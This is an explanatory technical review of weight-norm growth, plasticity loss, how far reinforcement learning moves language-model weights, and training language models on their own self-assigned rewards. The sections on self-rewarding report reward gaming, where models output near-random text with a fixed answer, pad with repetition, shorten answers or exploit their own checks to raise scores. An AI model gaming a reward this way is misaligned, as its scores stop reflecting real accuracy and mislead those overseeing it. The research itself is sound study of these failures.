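If a weight vector has norm 5, a step of length 1 perpendicular to it raises the norm to √26, or about 5.1, and so does the opposite step. Training whose steps are always perpendicular to the current weights therefore increases the norm even when it moves back and forth without learning anything.

Unlike growth under Hebb's rule, this growth slows as the norm rises, because doubling the norm halves the gradient. *HyperTransfer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship. If the gradient has length G at a norm of 1, the fourth power of the norm grows by about 2η²G² a step, so the norm rises as the fourth root of the number of steps.

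Adam, a widely used training method, rescales the gradient so that its steps stay roughly the same length. If those steps are also perpendicular to the weights, the norm grows as the square root of the number of steps. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of square-root growth in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Under either rule, the norm grows without bound but does not become infinite in finite time.

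As the norm grows, the effective learning rate falls. With plain gradient steps it is proportional to η/‖w‖², because a larger norm makes each step shorter and also makes a step of any given length a smaller fraction of the weights. With steps of a fixed length, only the second effect applies, and the rate is proportional to η/‖w‖. Once the norm is much larger than its initial value, step t changes the weights by a fraction of about 1/√(2t) with plain gradient steps and 1/√t with fixed-length steps. That is 0.7% or 1% after 10,000 steps, and 0.07% or 0.1% after a million. The learning rate cancels out of these formulas because a higher rate also makes the norm grow faster.

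Weight decay of strength λ here removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm at each step, and the norm settles where this loss balances the growth. Each step then changes the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ), which is 1.4% for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Weight decay bounds the norm and changes how fast the network keeps learning, but it does not make the outputs smaller.

### Loss of plasticity

A falling effective learning rate helps a network settle on one fixed task by making its steps smaller, but it can harm a network that has to keep adapting. Researchers call the declining ability to learn new things loss of plasticity. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an old network's error minus a freshly initialised network's error after both train on the same new task.

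Agents trained by reward are prone to this problem even in an unchanging environment, because an agent's data change whenever its policy does and bootstrapping keeps changing its targets. As the agent improves, the rewards it predicts get larger, which can lead to larger errors, larger gradients and rapidly growing norms. Klein and colleagues list other possible causes, including neurons that stop responding, and consider the exact mechanisms unclear.

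Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, isolated the role of the weight norm by using a task with no pattern to learn. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for a standard set of images, then replaced the labels and trained it again, using 500 sets of labels in all. Performance on later tasks fell both with and without normalisation layers. With the layers, the norm grew and the outputs became less sensitive to changes in the weights, whereas without them the sensitivity rose to unstable levels.

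Rescaling the normalised network's weights to their original norm after each task let it keep learning as well as a fresh network. The rescaling did not change the network's outputs, so it must have helped by restoring the effective learning rate.

Lyle and colleagues turned this into a method called Normalize-and-Project, which adds normalisation layers throughout a network and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their starting norm. They tested it on 57 Atari games with Rainbow, a successor to DQN. With a constant learning rate, fixing the norm often made the agent worse, and in some games it hardly improved. The growing norm had been gradually lowering the effective learning rate, and the agent had depended on this unplanned schedule. When the researchers explicitly lowered the learning rate during training, from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the fixed-norm agent outperformed both ordinary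 Rainbow and Rainbow with normalisation layers alone. This may also explain why weight decay often harms such agents, since it stops the effective learning rate from falling far enough.

The clearest benefit came when the task changed. The researchers trained agents on ten games in turn, for 20 million frames each, and then went through all ten again. In the second round, the fixed-norm agent learned about as well as a newly initialised network, while ordinary Rainbow did poorly in every game. The test was somewhat idealised because the researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule at each change of game, and an agent in the real world may not know when its task has changed.

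Yuan and colleagues have since shown that the norm of a fully scale-invariant network affects training only through the effective learning rate. They trained two versions of a language model based on GPT-2, one with a free norm and one with a fixed norm. The free-norm version improved faster at first, but the fixed-norm version finished with a lower error. When they matched the two versions' effective learning rates and running averages of past gradients, the error curves nearly coincided.

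This can easily make comparisons between fixed-norm and free-norm training unfair. In one test, both learning-rate schedules nominally ended at 10% of their peak, but the effective rate ended at 10% with a fixed norm and 4.7% with a free one.

### Training at a fixed norm

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, an agent that projects its weights onto a sphere of radius 1 after every update. The paper tests it on 57 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid robot run, with 1 million samples of experience per task.

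| Agent | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 0.848 |
| Simba, its predecessor | 0.818 |
| BRO | 0.807 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.749 |

Simba controls its norms with normalisation layers and weight decay. In the tasks where the researchers tracked both agents, SimbaV2's norms and effective learning rate stayed stable while Simba's fluctuated. SimbaV2 also changed how the agent scales and predicts rewards, so its higher score cannot be attributed to the projection alone.

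Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, measured how much each part of a similar agent contributes. Their agent combines projection with batch normalisation, which standardises signals across a batch of examples, and a cross-entropy loss. The network assigns probabilities to 101 possible reward totals rather than estimating one number, and the loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the target. On 55 control tasks, XQC performed about as well as SimbaV2 while using roughly 4.5 times fewer weights. Removing the projection let the weight norm grow, drove the effective learning rate towards zero and reduced performance, but replacing either batch normalisation or the cross-entropy loss reduced performance more.

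A fixed weight norm also did not guarantee a steady effective learning rate. When Palenicek and colleagues trained XQC with the more usual squared-error loss, the effective learning rate rose about tenfold during training, even though the projection held the norm constant. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, which has no fixed limit when the agent bootstraps. With cross-entropy, the norm of the gradient with respect to the network's outputs is at most √2. Keeping the steps small therefore requires limiting the error signal as well as the weight norm.

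Oh and colleagues propose a gentler constraint that moves each layer's norm a fixed fraction of the way back to its starting value after every update. The weights can still grow, but they prove that the norm stays bounded. They tested the method on image classification, not on agents trained by reward.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) applies fixed-norm training to language models during pretraining, before any reward is used. At the largest scale in the paper, fixed-norm training was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong free-norm baseline. The paper also proves that weight decay has almost no effect on fixed-norm weights when steps are small, because projecting the weights back to their fixed norm undoes the shrinkage.

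### How far reward moves a language model

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model only after it has learned from a huge amount of text. The model's weights barely move during this stage. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after it and found at least 68.5% of the weights unchanged in every case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, yet 86% of its weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, left only 6–15% unchanged.

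These figures depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference up to 0.00001, so a weight that rose from 0.00001 to 0.000018 would count as unchanged despite growing by 80%. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance proportional to each weight's size and found lower shares of unchanged weights, though on a partly different set of models.

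Rounding also hides many small weight changes. Most language models calculate in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% looked unchanged from one training step to the next after rounding.

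| Study | Period | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | whole training stage | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | whole training stage | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | one step | about 99% | – |

The 16-bit format cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. At the learning rate in these experiments, Adam typically moves a weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per step, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. The small steps usually accumulate in a separate 32-bit copy of the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky cite evidence that the sparsity disappears when the whole model trains in 32 bits, and Zhu and colleagues removed most of it by raising the learning rate.

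Training purely in 16 bits, without a 32-bit copy of the weights, loses small updates and leaves many weights frozen. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found that it froze between 36% and 99% of the weights, depending on the learning rate.

Rounding only partly explains which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that began with the same weights but were trained on different data with different methods. In one block of the network, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55–60%, more than the 37–47% expected by chance. They argue that the structure of the original model steers the updates towards particular weights.

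How far the weights move in total is more informative than the share of weights that change. Shiromani divided this distance by the norm of the starting weights. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, moved the weights by 0.064–0.15% of their starting norm. Supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15%, and long periods of training on text by about 37%.

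The norm changes by even less. Moving the weights by 0.15% can change their norm by at most 0.15%, and if the movement is perpendicular to the weights, the norm rises by only about one part in a million.

Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning also nearly preserves the spectrum of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning distorts it. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and the spectrum is the list of those amounts, known as singular values. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it stays the same if the spectrum does. The network's behaviour can still change, because rotating a matrix preserves its spectrum but can alter what the network computes.

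In *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning visibly changed about 5% of the weights, and most of the change happened in the first 200–400 steps.

None of this proves that the norm would stay bounded if training continued forever. Suppose each round moved the weights by 0.1% of their norm. The norm would double in about 700 rounds if every move pointed straight outwards, but in about 1.4 million if every move were perpendicular to the weights.

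The small movements also partly reflect the learning rates that developers choose. Miahi and Belilovsky found that learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, so runs that move the weights much further may fail. Most of the runs in these studies used external rewards, but a low learning rate limits movement whatever the source of the reward. A model that rewards itself under similar settings would probably also keep a steady norm, even if its behaviour collapsed.

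### Small movements with large effects

Shiromani measured how much behaviour changes for a given amount of movement in the weights. The method compares a model's next-token predictions on a fixed text before and after a small change in the weights. It measures the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. For a small movement of relative size r,

KL ≈ c·r²,

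where c depends on the direction of the movement. Shiromani defines an update's leverage as its c divided by the average c for random directions. A leverage of 1 means that the update affects predictions no more than a random change of the same size. Because the effect grows as the square of the distance, a random change would have to be ten times as large to match an update with a leverage of 100.

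| Training stage | Movement relative to the norm | Leverage | Size of a random change with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of learning from text | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 | about the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 | about 2.3 times as large |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.064–0.15% | 388–1,508 | 20–39 times as large |
| Direct preference optimisation | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 | 19–150 times as large |

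Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Shiromani attributes the low leverage of learning from text to noise from individual training steps, which accumulates over hundreds of thousands of steps until it makes up most of the distance the weights move. Low leverage therefore does not mean that the model learns nothing at that stage.

Leverage can vary within one kind of training. In Shiromani's experiments, it usually fell as supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation moved the weights further. In short runs of reinforcement learning on a small model, it stayed between about 200 and 320. Leverage measures only how strongly an update changes a model's predictions, not whether it improves them.

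Runwal and colleagues found an example of that difference when they gave several models an extra stage of training on mathematics, code and science texts before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning then changed the weights in nearly the same way whether or not a model had gone through the extra stage. Models with the extra stage finished with average scores of 29 to 42 on six reasoning benchmarks. Most models without it improved much less, and their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed close to zero. It was not possible to tell from the number or location of the changed weights which models had learned to solve the problems.

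Even the changes in output can be concentrated at a small share of token positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the next-token predictions of a 32-billion-weight model before and after reinforcement learning. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of token positions with one training method and more than 98% with another.

The researchers then had the original model write answers, but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. As they replaced more tokens, accuracy rose to the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's answers brought its accuracy back down. Two models could therefore look nearly identical when averaged over all tokens, even though one solves many more problems.

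### Weight norm and output norm

The size of a network's outputs is a separate quantity from the size of its weights. For a single weight matrix W with input x, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* uses the bound

‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖x‖,

so fixing the weight norm does limit the output. But the limit is loose. A square matrix with 4,096 inputs that stretches all directions equally produces outputs only 1/64 as long as the bound allows. Training could turn the weights towards one particular input and lengthen that output up to 64-fold without changing the weight norm at all. In the paper's own training runs, the output sizes that it tracked stayed bounded and did not increase with scale.

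Training by reward can make a network's outputs noticeably larger. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied image generators that turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, a list of numbers that determines how the picture changes. The researchers trained the generators to score highly with separate models that predict which images people prefer. In one generator, three training methods each increased the velocity's norm, or overall size, by 5–15%. The resulting pictures earned higher rewards but had exaggerated contrast, overly sharp edges and unnatural colours.

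Shortening the velocity to its original length while the trained network generated pictures did not solve the problem. In one test the reward stayed at 0.869, but the pictures still had unnatural lighting and overly sharp edges. Pan and colleagues conclude that the rest of the network had adapted to the longer velocities.

They instead added a training penalty that applies only when the velocity is longer than the original model's. Across two generators, three training methods and two reward models, the penalty improved image quality as judged by other AI models and preserved most of the gain in reward.

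## What happens when a language model rewards its own answers?

When a language model trains on the scores it gives its own answers, its weight norm will probably stay steady. But its answers can become less varied, and its accuracy can fall while the scores keep rising.

Developers use such scores because someone would otherwise have to supply a reference answer or a test for every training problem, which becomes harder as models approach expert level.

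### Scoring without an answer key

The table lists the main internal rewards. T is the number of tokens in a response, pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary at position t, and yₜ is the token it generated there. U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has most of the probability.

| Reward | Score of one response |
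|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common among N samples, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U‖pₜ) |
| Low token entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Answer probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) |

Intuitor uses self-certainty as its score. *TTRL* (2025) applies the majority vote to the test problems, so the model adapts to the test without seeing the answers. This method is called test-time reinforcement learning.

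Small differences between reward formulas can change what a model learns. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the answer probability is 0.81 for a two-token response and 0.12 for a twenty-token response, but the average log-probability is the same for both. A model rewarded for answer probability can therefore raise its score just by writing shorter responses.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be incorrect, or it may be correct but lose the vote by chance. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 55% of the time. A vote among three samples is wrong about 43% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples is wrong about 16% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 45% of the time, adding samples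 makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

### Sharpening

All of these rewards favour what the model already tends to write. He and colleagues worked out where this leads for the majority vote. In their analysis, each round of training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. If the favourite answer has probability p, the best policy for that round gives it

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

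Each round multiplies the odds of the favourite answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a favourite that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. The other answers shrink in proportion, so one that starts at 30% falls to 18%, 8% and then 3%.

Real training takes only a partial step towards this optimum before the next vote. He and colleagues conclude that the favourite's probability still approaches 1 if the favourite never changes and every update raises its probability. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to the confidence rewards.

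The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Sharpening raises accuracy from 40% to nearly 100% if the model's most likely answer is correct, but lowers it from 30% to nearly zero if the 30% answer is correct.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training raised the probability of the model's original top answer.

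### Two answers and one gap

A model with two possible answers shows how little has to grow for variety to disappear. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a reward for agreement, in which each answer earns the probability that another sample would match it. Each answer has a logit, which is its score before softmax. Under ordinary gradient training, the logit of answer i changes at the rate

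zᵢ′ = pᵢ(pᵢ − S), where S = Σⱼ pⱼ².

S is the average reward, so answers that are more popular than average gain and the rest lose. With two answers of probability p and 1 − p, the gap d between their logits obeys

d′ = 2p(1 − p)(2p − 1), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The factor 2p − 1 makes the gap grow whenever one answer leads, and the factor p(1 − p) slows the growth as the samples come to agree. Once p is close to 1, the equation is approximately d′ = 2e^(−d), so d grows roughly as ln(2t), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

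| Time t | Gap d | Probability of the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 99.95% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 99.99995% |

The gap grows without bound, but too slowly to alarm anyone monitoring the size of the logits. By t = 100, the model has almost stopped giving the other answer. Capping the gap at 7.6 would make the loop bounded, but the model would still give the same answer almost every time.

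Majority voting works in much the same way. For votes among three samples, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the same expression, p(1 − p)(2p − 1), up to a constant factor.

### The rise and the fall

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and received the majority-vote reward. The researchers trained it separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets.

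At its best, the self-rewarded model was about twice as accurate as the original on the test problems. On two of the training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps, at three quarters of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped.

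After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The text's token entropy was very high after the collapse, so a monitor that looked only for low token entropy would have missed the loss of variety in the final answers.

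He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied four training settings across five internal rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually.
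- With answer probability, the responses became too short.
- With the two entropy-based rewards (token entropy and average log-probability), the model padded its responses with repeated text. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raises the average confidence per token.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training at the peak worked well, and they needed correct answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems to find it. Training on the easiest third of the problems kept the model from collapsing over three passes through the data, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the original model's votes agreed.

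The remaining remedy was to collect the votes once, from the original model, and use them as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable, and the model performed about as well as with fresh votes. Fixed labels can be just as wrong as fresh ones, but they remove the feedback from weights to reward, since changing the weights no longer changes the reward for a given answer.

### Why more problems make collapse likelier

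Sharpening alone would make the model settle on the answer it was already most likely to give to each problem. It doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem, or why the size of the training set matters.

He and colleagues measured that effect by training for 600 steps in each run, on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO. With 32 or 128 problems the model stayed stable, and with 512 or more it learned to earn the reward without being right. In a more extreme test, they picked 32 problems on which the model's votes were almost all wrong. The model became fixed on the wrong answers to those problems, but its accuracy on two competitions improved.

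Ding attributes this to the weights that the problems share. In a simplified model with two possible answers per problem, each problem's logit has a private part and a part shared with all the other problems, such as a general preference for one answer. With N problems, each private part receives 1/N of the training, while every problem trains the shared part.

If half the problems lean each way, these pushes initially cancel. Random sampling upsets the balance slightly, and the imbalance grows while the problems remain undecided (for votes among three samples, a probability between 21% and 79%). Beyond that range, a problem resists the common push. A larger set of problems takes longer to become certain, which gives the shared part more time to grow.

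Ding's simulations put the critical number of problems at about

N = 2.6 / (m² · ln[0.096/F]),

where m is the strength of the shared part and F is the value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) at the start. With m = 0.1, a model that begins 60% sure of each answer collapses above about 370 problems, and one that begins 75% sure above about 10,000. Doubling m divides both numbers by four. If the model begins more than 79% sure, the simplified model does not collapse at any size.

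Ding then trained a small transformer with the same kind of reward. Removing the shared direction from its output layer prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. The theory ranked individual runs by risk but underestimated how many would collapse. Ding also tested a bonus for spreading answers evenly across each batch, which stopped the drift towards one common answer, but another shared pattern emerged and accuracy still fell.

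Hwang and Hwang trained a language model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and its answers to most of the questions settled on the same letter, which fits the idea of a shared push. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis and proposes blocking updates on the final answer's tokens, so that training changes only the reasoning before them.

### Collapse as a measurement

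Models differ greatly in how long they can train this way before collapsing. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which the accuracy of the self-assigned rewards falls below 1%. They measured it for seven models, using settings that speed up the collapse, and it ranged from 14 to 195 steps.

The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Developers could therefore use a deliberately short-lived run to choose which model to train. Testing all seven models required no answer key and took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training each of them on correct answers. However, seven models from three families are a small sample.

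A model's initial uncertainty does not by itself predict the outcome. In a comparison of four models by He and colleagues, the two base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned relatives but collapsed sooner, apparently because their early preferences were less often right.

### Confidence rewards for code

Majority voting is hard to apply to programming because two correct programs can look completely different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 6,753 programming problems and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a separate collection.

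With the test-based reward, the model solved 15.4% of the problems at step 100. Rewarding low token entropy briefly did better, reaching 16.6% at step 30 before declining. Rewarding self-certainty did worst, falling to 9.3% by step 200.

In the main comparison, all four confidence rewards shortened the responses, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With the test-based reward, responses stayed at around 5,300 tokens. Under the confidence rewards, the model stopped working through the problems at length and became more confident in both right and wrong programs, so its confidence became a less reliable sign of which programs were right.

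A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Here it only slowed the damage. With self-certainty and the penalty, the model still solved 13.0% of problems at step 80, but its responses had already shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. With token entropy, the run with the penalty ended at 12.7%, slightly below the 13.9% without it. Shafayat and colleagues' model also collapsed despite a small KL penalty.

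Jin and colleagues also checked whether training with the test-based reward could repair the model afterwards. After 50 steps of training on self-certainty, 40 steps with the test-based reward brought the model to 15.1%, close to the result of using that reward from the start. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the same 40 steps brought it only to 12.0%. The other confidence rewards did less lasting damage.

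When training allowed longer responses, a random reward, used as a control, gave 15.2%. The best of the four confidence rewards gave 14.5%, and a reward based on tests gave 18.5%. Some of the early gains from internal rewards may therefore have little to do with the information in the reward.

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, was an exception. It solved 41.5% of one set of problems after training on self-certainty and 34.6% after training on tests. On a newer set, the two training methods gave about the same results, 26.3% and 26.5%. Self-certainty's advantage on the first set lasted until the run ended at step 105. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a 7-billion-weight model did better with tests.

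### How much exploration prevents collapse

The natural stabilising term for this loop is one that keeps the answers spread out, which researchers call exploration. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong it has to be. To the agreement reward they added a pull of strength c towards the uniform policy, which gives each of n answers a probability of 1/n:

zᵢ′ = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ).

Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate of change to zero gives either the uniform policy or

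c = [n/(n − 1)] · M(1 − M).

The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/[4(n − 1)]. If the pull c is stronger than this, there is no resting point with a leader, so the model always ends up at the uniform policy. The uniform policy is unstable when c is below 1/n, because even a tiny lead grows faster than the pull can reduce it. Hwang and Hwang prove that these two values of c separate three regimes for any n of at least 3. For ten answers, the two values are 0.10 and about 0.28.

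| Pull c, with ten answers | Leader starts at 20% | Leader starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ends at 95% | ends at 95% |
| 0.20 | ends at 10% | ends at 76% |
| 0.25 | ends at 10% | ends at 66% |
| 0.30 | ends at 10% | ends at 10% |

When the pull is below 0.10, only collapsed policies are stable, and when it is above 0.28, only the even spread is. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting point. A pull of 0.2 can hold back a leading answer at 20% but not one at 50%, so a weaker pull can prevent collapse early in training than later.

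A model pulled to an even spread over ten answers is guessing at random, because it has lost its preference for the right answer as well as for the wrong ones. The pull also cannot correct a model that favours a wrong answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that a term which treats all answers alike never changes their order within a single problem, so it affects how strongly the model favours its top answer but not which answer that is.

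The boundaries also depend on the reward. For majority votes among 16 samples, the boundaries for ten answers move to about 0.36 and 0.77. In this model, raising the sampling temperature (a common way to get more varied answers) changes only how fast the collapse happens and does not create a boundary.

### Where the term enters the update

The same exploration term can succeed or fail depending on where a programmer adds it. GRPO, a widely used training method, divides the rewards in each group of samples by their standard deviation. This division also rescales the exploration term if it was added to the reward beforehand, but not if it is added afterwards.

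Hwang and Hwang's example is a bonus for rare answers. If k of the G samples in a group give a certain answer, each of them earns an extra −c·ln(k/G). Near collapse, a typical group with any disagreement has G − 1 samples of the favourite and one of something else. The favourite is ahead by 1 in the vote, and the rare answer is ahead by c·ln(G − 1) in the bonus. The rare answer therefore gains if

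c > 1/ln(G − 1),

which is 0.514 for groups of eight.

The votes in such a group have a standard deviation of √(G − 1)/G, or 0.33 for eight samples. Dividing by it roughly triples the favourite answer's lead, so a bonus added after the division has to be three times as strong to offset it. This raises the threshold near collapse to 1.55. When the answers are still varied, this threshold is lower, at about 1.38 for free-form answers.

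A program can mix some of the uniform policy into the model after each step instead of adding a term to the training objective. The amount of mixing needed then depends on the learning rate, so an amount that works at one learning rate may fail at another.

The researchers tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them, then trained for 200 steps with groups of eight. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples, and left out problems where one answer already dominated at the start.

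| Training | Problems collapsed at step 200 |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 66–79% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0–2% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 62–77% |

Trying other strengths placed the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted.

The model that avoided collapse was worse than the collapsed model at solving a problem in one try, but better when given 32 tries. Pass@1, the chance that one sampled solution is right, was 0.365 with the bonus applied before the division, barely above the untrained model's 0.354. Ordinary training without the bonus, which collapsed the model, reached 0.481. Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 samples is right, was 0.710 with the bonus and 0.561 without it, so the collapsed model had lost correct answers that the other model could still produce.

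Those extra answers help only if something can pick them out. When a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 0.569 after training with the bonus and 0.526 after training without it. The untrained model scored 0.603, so both kinds of training lowered accuracy for this use.

The theory treats one problem at a time, whereas Ding's work suggests that the worst collapses come from many problems together. The mathematics experiment tested only one family of models, on problems chosen using the answer key. The thresholds are better evidence of how the parts of an update interact than of which settings a developer should use.

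### When wrong votes do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, make the best case for internal rewards. They argue that training on votes works, even though so many votes are wrong, because a model learns from a whole batch of problems at once, and each problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

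If the errors caused by wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. Over a batch of B problems, their sum grows as √B, while the useful signal, which the problems share, grows in proportion to B once the batch is large. Quadrupling a large batch therefore roughly halves the relative error, whatever the share of wrong votes.

Wilson and colleagues measured the updates on five models, rewarding the same responses once by majority vote and once by correct answer. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

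Tests with deliberate errors in the rewards confirmed the explanation. Reversing 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share systematically, by penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, ruined it.

This is consistent with the collapse experiments, because the measurements cover early training, when a model's mistakes still differ from problem to problem. Ding's theory describes how a small error shared across problems can grow from there, and a larger batch cannot cancel a shared error. Even in Wilson and colleagues' runs, the model that trained on correct answers finished ahead.

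Internal rewards are therefore most useful for short runs, or for small sets of problems at test time. Wilson et al. report that *TTRL* raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, measured by majority vote among 64 samples. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of one competition without a collapse, and accuracy also rose on another competition.

Gains at test time can be smaller than they look, because voting can also improve the original model's results. Shafayat and colleagues found that training gave a noticeable but limited improvement over voting with the original model. Training on a small problem set doesn't prevent a decline for every reward. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the decline was slower, but the self-certainty model still fell from 16% to 10%.

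### Checks from outside

A model that firmly prefers the wrong answer needs a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A larger batch or more exploration doesn't help. When the model's answers are put to a vote without such a signal, a popular wrong answer earns the reward and wins a larger share of each later vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool that checks the candidate answers, which can shift the reward to a less popular answer that is right.

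Many tasks are easier to check than to solve. One is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination is hard, but checking it takes simple arithmetic. In a study by He and colleagues, models judged their own Countdown solutions and were trained on the verdicts. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to exploit its own checking, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just above 60% to over 80%.

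He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the model still does the checking, so training can change how it judges answers as well as how it solves problems. The base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, whereas a calculator would not depend on the wording. The result supports choosing tasks that are easy to check more than letting a model check its own answers.

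*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with the consequences of the model's actions. The model writes programs that run in a simulated computer system, and it trains only on attempts that had a lasting, measurable benefit there. Three lines of models started from the same 7-billion-weight model and went through 13 versions each. Two improved overall. The third, which trained on the most successful earlier rounds instead of the latest ones, improved at first and then lost most of its gains.

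The environment selects for whatever it measures, and a model can become good at that and nothing else. Dodgson and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that selection of this kind makes it impossible to optimise a stand-in for success. An outside criterion does prevent a model from succeeding merely by agreeing with itself, but it doesn't guarantee steady progress, as the third line shows.

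## What changes when a system can rewrite its learning rule or its reward?

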